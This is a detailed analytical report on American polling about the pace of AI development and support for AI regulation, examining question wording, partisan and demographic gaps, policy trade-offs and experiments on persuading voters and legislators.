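A pollster can also get a higher result by leaving out a middle answer. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage the risks, and advancing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. When Fox asked about the pace in January and offered "the right pace" as an answer, 6 in 10 said it was too fast. Many of the voters who preferred caution in December may have thought developers were already cautious enough, and the word "careful" is easy to agree with.

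In a March Quinnipiac University poll, a slight majority of respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected. That question measures surprise, so an enthusiast who had underestimated the technology would give the same answer as a worried parent.

### Party, age and sex

In every poll that reported results by party, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast, but the gap varied a lot.

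| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico, April (2024 Harris and Trump voters) | 49% | 46% | 3 |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Labow for AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Independents seemed to change the most between YouGov's two polls, with the share saying "too quickly" falling from 69% in May to 59% in June. This drop, too, comes mostly from the "Don't know" option. In June, 19% of independents said the pace was about right, so if 1% said "too slowly", about 21% didn't know. Among independents with a view, 75% (59/79) said "too quickly". The same calculation gives 77% for Democrats and 69% for Republicans, almost exactly their May results.

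The 22-point gap in September is harder to dismiss. Republicans were 12 points below their level in YouGov's June poll, which is probably more than chance would produce even between groups this small. By then President Trump had spoken against slowing AI down for fear of giving China an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and some Republicans may have followed his lead. AP-NORC's focus on the United States may also have mattered more to Republicans, who were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries like China highly important. Pollsters also define the parties differently. Pew, for example, counts people who lean toward a party with its members, while YouGov reports independents separately.

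In September, 54% of Republicans still said "too fast." If Republicans made up two-fifths of the sample, the margin of error on that figure is about 4.6 points, so the true share could be just under half.

The poll results differ even more by age. In YouGov's May poll, older people were clearly the most likely to say "too fast", and Fox News found the same in January. Pew found almost no difference, with every age group between 61% and 65%. In September, AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and older.

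The age gap in YouGov's May poll may be partly due to the missing "not sure" option. When Pew asked about AI's effect on society, 21% of people 65 and older were unsure, compared with 8% of those under 30. Suppose the same shares were unsure about the pace, and 63% of each group said "too quickly". Among people with a view, the "too fast" share would then be 63/79, or 80%, for the oldest group and 63/92, or 68%, for the youngest. YouGov's results were 79% and 64%. This match is only suggestive, because the "not sure" rates come from a different question. The missing option also can't explain AP-NORC's result, since almost everyone in that poll gave a view.

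The Fox and Pew polls give little evidence that young people are especially worried about the speed of AI. In Fox's December poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and older to want a careful approach, but in its January poll the older group was more likely to say "too fast". The December question mentioned China, which may have made speed more attractive to older voters. Young adults are gloomier about where AI is heading, however. In Pew's poll, 48% of those under 30 said it would be bad for society, compared with 35% of people 65 and older.

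The difference between men and women is more consistent. Pew found that 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly, and Fox also found that women were more likely than men to think so. In the Fox poll, White voters were more likely than others to say "too fast". In Pew's larger sample, majorities of White, Hispanic, Asian and Black adults all said AI was advancing too quickly.

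### What people may mean by "too fast"

In six of the seven polls, a majority chose "too fast", whether pollsters phoned people from the voter rolls, invited random addresses to join a panel or surveyed online volunteers. Sanders's claim that most Americans think AI is moving too fast is therefore well supported, although the share is closer to 65% when people can say they aren't sure.

The published answers don't separate "much too fast" from "a little too fast", so it is much less clear how strongly people hold the "too fast" view. Someone very worried about AI would give the same answer as someone mildly annoyed by it.

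Many people who say AI is moving too fast are not deeply pessimistic about it. In Pew's survey, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, but only 40% expected its effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative, so at least 23% hold the first view without the second. About half of adults also use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, so many people must be using AI while thinking it is moving too fast.

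Most people who say AI is advancing too quickly don't seem to expect a catastrophe. YouGov's June poll included a statement, adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a superintelligence (AI that exceeds human cognitive ability) would kill all of humanity, whoever built it. Only 22% agreed, and 50% disagreed. Since 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, at least 43% of adults said so without agreeing with the statement.

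People can also think AI is moving too fast without trusting Congress or federal agencies to slow it down. In Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. At least 30% of American adults must therefore both think AI is advancing too quickly and doubt that the government can regulate it well.

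## Which rules people support, and at what cost

In polls about regulation itself, most people want more of it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. Only 13% thought it was doing enough. Polls about the pace of AI can't show whether Americans want the rules that Sanders wants, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose a law to slow it down.

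About a week later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens a similar question with a wider range of answers. It found that 48% wanted AI "much more regulated" and another 27% wanted it somewhat more regulated. Only 4% wanted less regulation, 9% wanted no change and 11% weren't sure. Unlike the polls on pace, this one distinguished strong views from mild ones, and nearly two-thirds of the people who wanted more regulation wanted much more.

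Other pollsters found smaller majorities. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% favored stricter government oversight. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses a probability panel, 68% saw too little regulation in the summer of 2026, up from 65% in the spring, a rise that could be chance. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation in October, up from 60% in December 2025. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messages. Even among respondents who said they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation.

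People who want "more regulation" may want different rules, though. When Quinnipiac University asked about AI-generated images and audio in political ads, more than eight in ten respondents wanted a federal rule, but they were split between requiring disclosure (45%) and a ban (38%). Another 11% wanted no rules.

### What people would give up for safety rules

Unlike those questions, one of Gallup's mentioned a drawback, slower AI development. Vigers and Lall report that 80% wanted the government to maintain safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Rules had the support of 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents.

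This is good evidence that people value safety over speed, but weaker evidence that they want new laws, because respondents who chose speed had to accept a cut in existing protections. Demand Progress's *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports a question closer to Sanders's demand. In that poll, 57% of voters wanted AI companies to face more government oversight, even if progress slowed. The samples differ, but the change in wording from "maintain" to "more" probably explains much of the 23-point gap. Demand Progress campaigns for regulation, so it had no reason to want the lower number.

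Opponents of strict rules usually warn about losing to China, and that argument has more effect than warnings about slower progress. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might allow countries like China to take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43% of them and strict regulation for 33%, while 23% weren't sure.

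*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports more support for rules. In an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. This result may be closer to Napolitan's than it looks, because Napolitan's 43% becomes 57% (43/76) when unsure respondents are excluded.

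POLITICO's *Poll*, a May 2026 article on Republican divisions over AI, reports the views of 2024 Trump voters, who should find the China argument most persuasive. Among those who don't identify with the MAGA movement, 54% put safety and good regulation first, even if China developed AI faster. MAGA Trump voters split evenly.

| Poll | Drawback of rules named in the question | Chose rules or safety | Chose speed or fewer rules |
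|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall for Gallup, adults, spring 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Demand Progress, registered voters, September 2025 | Slower progress | 57% | not reported |
| Napolitan News Service, registered voters, March 2026 | Countries like China might lead | 43% | 33% |
| POLITICO, non-MAGA Trump voters, published May 2026 | China develops AI faster | 54% | not reported |
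| POLITICO, MAGA Trump voters, published May 2026 | China develops AI faster | 42% | 42% |

The table mixes different groups and questions, so it can't measure how much mentioning China reduces support. But speed isn't the most popular choice in any row, even among MAGA voters.

In September, AP-NORC had people rate each government priority separately. The results appear in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026; the second author is the Associated Press reporter Linley Sanders). About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy that highly. Only about half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans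 think about the global AI race* (2026) similarly found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

Respondents rated each priority separately and could call all of them important, so these results don't show what anyone would give up. The ranking still favors Sanders, who talks far more about workers and human control than about China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about workers and human control, according to Labow.

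There is less agreement on how to protect workers. In Blue Rose Research's March survey, 54% wanted the government to make sure that people who lose jobs to AI can get new ones, 17% preferred direct payments and 15% wanted no intervention. To fund a program for these workers, 49% chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI and 27% chose a tax on fortunes above $50 million, although taxing the rich is one of Sanders's best-known causes.

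### How AI ranks against other issues

People who want a rule won't necessarily vote based on it, and most voters care more about other issues. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's March deck. But in Navigator's polls, which ask people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, the share picking AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise of any issue that year.

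Only 21% of Navigator Research's respondents put AI in their top five issues, level with crime and taxes, while 61% picked inflation and living costs, 44% picked jobs and the economy, and 41% picked healthcare. Since 66% wanted more regulation, at least 45% wanted it but left AI out of their top five. The list may understate AI's importance a little, because someone afraid of losing a job to AI could have picked "jobs and the economy" instead.

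AI ranked even lower in another autumn poll. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September survey of 1,502 registered voters for a new group led by Alex Bores, a New York politician whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. Voters in both parties agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI, which is almost exactly Sanders's message. Yet AI came last among the 13 issues they said they cared about, even though the group had reason to hope it would rank higher.

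AI looks far more pressing when voters don't have to weigh it against other issues. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a May Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent. A lawmaker who read only that poll would expect AI to dominate the next election.

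Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Opinion could then move quickly, though Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to move it. Navigator's figures are consistent with AI rising quickly among voters' concerns, but they don't show what caused the rise.

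### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Many people who want regulation doubt that the government will do it well. A Fox News poll in January found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government to regulate AI properly, a share that had barely changed since 2023. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds of adults thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use. Republicans were about evenly divided, while most Democrats and independents were doubtful.

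Both Sanders and an opponent of regulation could cite these results. Someone who thinks officials are incompetent and someone who thinks they serve billionaires would both tell CBS that policy will fail, but the second might want a much stronger law.

The doubts affect whom people want in charge. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, only 24% of voters said Congress should oversee AI, while 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments and 11% the president. About 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. When POLITICO asked who should set the rules, 59% of Trump voters chose the federal government and 24% the states. Among Harris voters, 51% chose the federal government and 27% the states. The federal government includes agencies as well as Congress, which may explain part of the difference between the two polls.

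More people trust experts than politicians to regulate AI. Navigator Research let people name up to three bodies they would most trust with the job. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies and an international organization each got 21%, and 17% trusted none of the choices. A Harvard CAPS/Harris survey, reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Congress could satisfy many of these people by passing a law that gives the daily work of regulation to such a body.

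Neither party has a clear lead on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, Labow reports. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side would handle AI better. Although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, the Democrats had not gained much from it.

People are also wary of preemption, a federal bar on state rules, but many have no firm view. YouGov found 40% against blocking state AI laws, 31% in favor and 30% not sure. When the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that often polls on AI, offered a compromise option, half of respondents wanted states to regulate until Congress passes a law, 20% wanted states free to set their own rules and 16% wanted to block state rules. These figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

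### Standards, a ban or no rules

The same survey is the best available test of which kind of regulation people prefer, because it set different policies against each other. In June 2026, the institute questioned 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the three policies, which respondents compared two at a time:

- **No regulation:** Users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and companies that make AI models would face no additional rules.
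- **Mandatory standards:** Companies would have to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including guardrails to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control.
- **Temporary ban:** Building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal until further research proved them safe.

| Choice | All | Not sure | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
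|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78–8 | 14 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Standards or a ban | 66–21 | 13 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |
| A ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 19 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |

The ban gets 63% when the alternative is no rules, but only 21% when the alternative is standards. If the same people answered all three questions, and everyone whose first choice is a ban or no rules would choose standards second, then the ban is the first choice of about 21%. The other 42 points of its 63% come mostly from people who would rather have standards. The institute similarly interprets the result as a rejection of having no rules rather than a call for prohibition.

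The AI Policy Institute takes a side on regulation. Its 2023 launch statement, *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI*, set out a plan to use polling to build relationships with lawmakers and said that public support gives politicians an incentive to back "AI slowdown policies". The institute's website describes it as an independent research organization and says that its founder, Daniel Colson, also runs the AI Policy Network, a lobbying nonprofit.

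The wording favored standards. The institute writes that most of its policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, but these three did not. The description of standards includes two frightening things they would prevent but doesn't mention drawbacks such as slower innovation or an advantage for China. "No regulation" is also easy to reject, because few politicians argue for having none at all. By the definition used earlier, these are only partly forced-choice questions, since respondents had to choose but weren't told the drawbacks of standards.

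The order of the questions may also have raised support. If the institute asked them in the order it published them, respondents had already read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and had said whether they agreed that there is a "serious risk of losing control" of AI systems. The institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers, but YouGov used identical wording, so the repeat could check for bias in the panel but not in the questions.

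Other questions in the same survey were worded more fairly, and respondents still favored standards by wide margins. A bill requiring safety tests before release had 71% support and 13% opposition, even though respondents read that it could slow innovation and give the government too much control. Respondents preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and standards led by the government to standards led by companies by 62% to 24%. Government testing for national security risks had the smallest margin of the survey's eight questions on federal oversight of advanced AI, at 36 points (59% to 23%). A separate question on working with other countries on shared safety standards had a 29-point margin (55% to 26%), after respondents read that this could slow American progress while China pressed ahead. Slanted wording may well have inflated the 70-point margin over no regulation,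 but it is unlikely to have created the majority.

POLITICO's results for Trump voters support this. Only 13% wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide. About three in four wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies to work out. Those are very different policies, and some people who chose broad principles might be satisfied with rules that Sanders would consider worthless. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told POLITICO that Republican voters were not persuaded by the case for no regulation. He also thought Americans did not want to "shut the whole thing down".

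### A pause and a ban on superintelligence

In September, Sanders's office announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Six days later, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters, in which 68% were in favor and 25% against. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

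The progressive news site Common Dreams reported these results without printing the question or saying whether anyone had paid Data for Progress to ask it. This leaves some doubt about the 68%, because it is unclear whether respondents knew that Sanders was behind the bill or had read an argument against it. As the site describes it, the question also combined two policies, so respondents who supported the pause but not the permanent ban could not say so.

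The 68% can be consistent with the 21% who chose a ban over standards in June, because the questions offer different alternatives. Asking people whether they support a bill encourages them to compare it with doing nothing, and 63% supported a ban in June when that was the alternative. Sanders's bill also includes a regulator and safety rules, so people who mainly want standards can support it. The poll doesn't show how many of them would still choose the bill if Congress offered the standards without the pause.

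An earlier result has the same limitation. In October 2025, 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, sponsored the survey. Only 17% thought AI as capable as human experts should never be developed, while 40% wanted to halt its development until developers could prove it controllable and safe. That question wasn't about superintelligence, but the answers suggest that many people who would stop AI development would let it resume under certain conditions.

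The June survey supports the same conclusion. In it, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 61% agreed with that statement but did not choose the ban over standards. Agreeing with a reasonable-sounding statement is easier than choosing between policies, and "smarter than humans" sets a higher threshold than "more powerful than today's systems". There is little evidence of support for a permanent ban with no exception for proven safety.

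### Data centers

Sanders's call for a moratorium on new data centers draws on strong local opposition. In March, Quinnipiac University found 65% of adults against an AI data center in their community and 24% in favor. A later Fox News poll found 70% of voters opposed, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Opposition was lower in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that let people stay neutral, with 49% opposed, 21% in favor and 30% neutral.

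The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) shows that opposition to data centers also depends on whether their AI systems must follow safety standards. When the data centers would have no AI-specific rules, 57% of respondents chose to keep new ones out of their community and 21% chose to allow them. When the AI systems had to follow safety standards, 38% chose to keep the data centers out and 47% chose to allow them. The margin of error on that 9-point lead is nearly 8 points, so the lead is less certain than the paper suggests.

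The lead also comes almost entirely from Republicans, who preferred regulated data centers to none by 54% to 29%. Democrats split 44% to 44% and independents 42% to 41%. The institute writes that majorities of both parties, 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans, accept a local data center with guardrails. That question offered only a data center with guardrails or one without, so respondents who wanted no data center could not choose that option.

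It's odd that AI safety rules won over so many opponents of data centers. Among people who told Quinnipiac University they opposed a local data center, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The institute's guardrails covered safety, security, transparency and help for workers, but not power bills or water. Perhaps some people oppose data centers because of AI itself, which was not on Quinnipiac's list of reasons. Others may have chosen the regulated option because it sounded like a sensible compromise. A promise to protect households from higher bills might win over more opponents, but the institute didn't test one.

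None of these polls measured support for Sanders's proposal, a temporary nationwide halt to data center construction. Some people may oppose a data center near their home but welcome one in another state, and others may accept a short national pause but not a permanent local ban.

The surveys therefore show the clearest support for binding safety rules, which respondents preferred to voluntary review, company standards, no regulation and a ban. The moratorium, the pause and the ban on superintelligence do well mainly when the alternative is no regulation. On this evidence, a senator who voted for mandatory safety testing and against a pause would be closer to most voters than one who opposed both.

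## Experiments on voters and lawmakers

Sanders cited polls to change minds. He assumed that people respond to hearing what most Americans think, and to an appeal against "the billionaires". Randomized experiments can test whether either works, which surveys can't do.

No published experiment appears to have used the post. Researchers have tested similar appeals on voters and given lawmakers opinion data, though often on subjects other than AI.

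### Blue Rose's video tests

Blue Rose Research, very likely the source of Sanders's 77% figure, has tested messages much like his. Between January 2025 and March 2026, it ran survey experiments on more than 1,000 political videos made in the style of social media posts. According to a slide in its March deck, videos with a populist message about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did.

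The slide doesn't describe the procedure, but Grow Progress, which sells similar tests, explains the usual one in *Standing Out From the Noise*. Each respondent watches either the ad or an unrelated placebo ad, chosen at random, and the company compares the two groups' answers. If 48% of the placebo group and 50% of the other group support Democrats, the ad's estimated effect is 2 percentage points.

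Campaigns pay for these tests because even experienced consultants can't reliably tell which ads will work, Lempinen (2024) reported in a summary of research co-authored at the University of California, Berkeley. In that research, *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed 146 experiments by 51 campaigns, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. They had every test in one platform's archive for 2018 and 2020, so nobody could have left out disappointing results. Blue Rose doesn't say on its slide whether it included every video it tested.

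A firm that tests many videos will also find some that score well by chance. Suppose it tested 1,000 videos that had no effect, showing each to 1,000 people and a placebo to another 1,000. If about half of viewers support Democrats, around 37 of the videos would appear to raise that support by more than 4 points. Chance affects the average for a whole topic much less than the result for one video, so it is a weaker explanation for Blue Rose's ranking of topics.

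A bigger problem is that random assignment makes it fair to compare a video with its placebo, but not to compare one topic with another. The AI videos may have had better writers or more likable presenters than the videos on topics such as healthcare. Their arguments may also have interested viewers more because they were less familiar.

The slide's example script combines several messages in one video. It includes the claim, criticized by ITIF, that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. It also promises a new job to anyone who loses one to AI, income protection of up to $250,000, free healthcare premiums and secure housing, all at the expense of the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. If the script wins people over, the reason may be the attack on billionaires or the promise of healthcare. Sanders's post offered no such benefits.

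A persuasion test measures only whether viewers change their answers, and a false claim can change them too, so the test can't show that the 75% projection lacks a credible basis. Blue Rose could find out how much the projection affects answers by testing the script with and without it.

Blue Rose measured support for Democrats, not for AI rules. Its tests therefore give Democratic candidates a reason to talk like Sanders, but they don't show that doing so increases support for regulation.

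### A pessimistic speech about AI

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment that measured demand for government action among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A randomly assigned group of 3,304 read no political statement. The others read three paragraphs about AI and automation attributed to a fictitious politician.

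The pessimistic version, which 2,650 people read, predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and the balanced one combined the two. Respondents then said whether they thought politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table gives the effects in percentage points, relative to people who read no statement.

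| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene to about 71%, from 64% among those who read no statement. This is a substantial effect for three paragraphs, but the conditions were unusually favorable because respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. People who see a post on X don't have to do this.

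The effect also didn't seem to last. When Battiston and colleagues re-surveyed 2,991 of the respondents about two months later, they found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention. A follow-up of that size could easily miss a remaining effect of 3 or 4 points. The US presidential election and the fall of Germany's government also came between the two surveys, and may have weakened the effect of a statement that people had read once.

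According to the paper's subtitle, politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people. The optimistic and balanced statements did reduce willingness to sign, but the pessimistic one, which is most like Sanders's message, had no clear effect. With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a change of up to about 2.5 points in either direction.

People's stated willingness to sign a petition is also a poor predictor of whether they will. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign one, but only around 3% did. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so it is unknown whether the pessimistic statement produced more signatures.

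The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. The pessimistic statement increased concern about job losses mainly among people who had been optimistic about technology, and its effects were similar across the political spectrum. Most of Sanders's followers on X probably share his worries already, so his posts would probably change fewer minds among them than among a more skeptical audience.

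Opponents of regulation can move opinion too. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidizing AI use.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

The three-country experiment used a fictitious politician, but Sanders is one of the best-known politicians on the American left, and his name could attract some people to a proposal and put others off. Political scientists call a party's or politician's position a *party cue* when people use it as a shortcut to forming their own. No published experiment appears to have tested party cues on AI rules, so the best evidence comes from other issues.

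Ma and Miles (2025) ran two survey experiments that randomly varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical US free trade agreement. Support fell significantly when respondents read that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. If the same is true of AI regulation, Republicans would support a bill less if they knew it was Sanders's.

But politicians can also win over people who disagree with them. EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, summarizes two studies with Midwestern state legislators in *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S.* The experimenters first surveyed constituents on contentious issues, such as tax increases. They then randomly assigned each person to receive either a control letter or a letter in which the legislator took a position the person opposed, and surveyed them again. Broockman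 and Butler report in *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?* that the letters significantly moved people toward the legislator's position.

These results don't conflict. The letters came from people's own representative and, as far as the summary shows, didn't present the issue as a fight between parties. Sanders represents only Vermonters. To most other Americans he is a famous politician from one side, and a Republican in Texas may react to his post much as respondents in the trade experiment reacted to the other party's support.

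People also discount a source that they think is against them. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had participants discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. Telling them beforehand that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive, so a 10-point shift in belief would shrink to about 7 points. The chatbot was still persuasive, which is mildly encouraging for Sanders, although people may discount a senator they see as biased more than they discount a chatbot.

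Bipartisan appeals on AI may be harder to make now than they were a few years ago. *How new issues become polarized* (2026), which draws on a survey of legislators and case studies, found broad early support for AI policy in both parties, partly because neither had an established position to follow. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians whose beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to match their politics. The researchers warned that politicians could easily exploit these divisions.

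Battiston and colleagues are less worried, because their statements made people's choice of petition less polarized. But they left out party names, which are probably what would divide people. The survey that Dolan describes can't answer the question either, because it recorded existing beliefs and didn't test what happens when a politician appeals to them. A simple test would be to show people the same AI bill under Sanders's name, a Republican senator's name, both names or neither.

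### Does knowing the majority view change minds?

Sanders led with poll numbers, so his post might also work through a *bandwagon effect*, in which people adopt a view because they learn that most others hold it. Experiments on other subjects have had mixed results, and no experiment appears to have tested whether learning that most Americans want AI rules makes people want them more.

Climate policy is a reasonable comparison because it also has broad support that people often underestimate. A German experiment corrected this misperception, and participants still remembered the true level of support two weeks later. But their own policy preferences and their plans to change their behavior stayed the same, according to the University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little to boost people’s support for action*. At first they found political action on the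 climate slightly more feasible, but this effect had faded by the second survey.

An American experiment with 2,688 people had a little more success. *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation* tested videos that corrected wrong impressions of what others thought about climate action, explained the policy, or did both. Support rose at first but fell back within several months. Combining the two approaches had one lasting effect, a relative reduction of more than 20% in strong opposition. For example, if 25% of people had been strongly opposed, fewer than 20% would have remained so.

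If this applies to AI, Sanders might do better to explain one specific rule alongside the poll results. He wrote that Congress should regulate AI, but the parts of his post quoted in press reports don't say how.

Correcting people's impressions can also backfire. In *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, researchers told people how many others supported a carbon tax, then let them donate to a group campaigning for climate policies. People who had underestimated support gave about as much as they would have otherwise, while those who had overestimated it gave less. But people who learned the true figure were willing to attend a discussion of climate policy for a smaller payment, perhaps because they felt less awkward once they knew where others stood.

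Almost nobody can have overestimated a figure as high as Sanders's 97%. But only 54% in the same survey chose government rules for AI companies, and a reader who thought the 97% referred to such rules might be disappointed to learn this. A campaigner who exaggerates support for a law may therefore lose some of the benefit when people learn the real figure.

### Sending poll results to lawmakers

Even if the post persuaded no voters, it could still work by giving members of Congress new information about public opinion. They may need it, because surveys have found that American legislators and their staff systematically misjudge what their constituents want. Two teams of researchers have tried to correct these misjudgments, with very different results.

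New Mexico's governor called a special legislative session for the summer of 2008. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals, then gave a randomly selected half of the legislators the results from their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' views.

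The survey reached an average of about 150 people in each of the 70 districts of New Mexico's lower house, for a margin of error of roughly 8 points per district. A legislator could not use it to distinguish 48% from 52%, but could learn from it that two-thirds of the district opposed a proposal.

However, the legislature has only 112 members, so each group in the experiment had at most 56. Without further statistical adjustment, the margin of error on a difference between two groups that small can be as much as 18 or 19 points. Only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance, and small experiments that do find an effect tend to overstate it.

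Legislators may also have shown the results to colleagues who hadn't received them, which would have made the two groups more alike and hidden part of the effect. Coppock reanalyzed the data in *Information Spillovers* (2014) and found evidence of this. In 2016, after correcting a coding error, he concluded that the evidence was too weak to show that this sharing had changed anyone's vote.

The second team, Kalla and Porter (2020), had much less success. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, they invited 2,346 sitting legislators to open an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, built from a large 2016 election survey. Congress has 535 members, so most of these legislators must have served in the states. Despite a lot of effort to reach them, only 11% opened the dashboard in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who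 opened it were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

### Why the results differ

The results differed partly because the New Mexico legislators received their poll results, while the others had to choose to look them up. Suppose a district poll changes the votes of 20% of the legislators who read it. If only 11% read it, about 2% of all the legislators will change their votes, and an experiment would need thousands of legislators to detect that effect reliably.

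The dashboard failed to inform even the legislators who opened it, which low readership can't explain. They may have only glanced at it, or trusted their own sense of their districts more than a survey. At most a few hundred legislators opened it, so a small improvement could also have gone undetected.

Timing probably also mattered. The New Mexico poll covered proposals that legislators were about to vote on, and many may not have known what voters thought about a new spending plan. The dashboard covered national policy questions from an election survey, which were not tied to a particular vote. On familiar issues, legislators may already have had firm impressions of public opinion that a webpage could not easily change.

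Another difference is that Butler and Nickerson measured votes, while Kalla and Porter measured how accurately legislators judged public opinion. A legislator could forget the exact percentage soon after reading it and still vote the way the district wants. The evidence is therefore compatible with lawmakers responding to polls when the results are local, they arrive shortly before a relevant vote, and someone makes sure the lawmakers see them.

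### A national figure on X

Sanders's post met none of those conditions. Neither team tested what happens when a politician publicly posts a national poll percentage, so applying their findings to his post involves some guesswork.

National polls contain almost no local information. The May Economist/YouGov poll had 1,549 respondents, an average of fewer than four for each of the 435 House districts. Members of Congress can still make a sensible guess about their own districts, because when 71% of the country and majorities of both parties say AI is moving too fast, most districts probably have a majority that agrees. But a member can dismiss that guess more easily than a survey of the district itself.

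A member of Congress also can't tell from the figures how to vote. The June poll, in which 71% of likely voters supported a bill requiring safety tests before release, would have been more useful to a member voting on such a bill.

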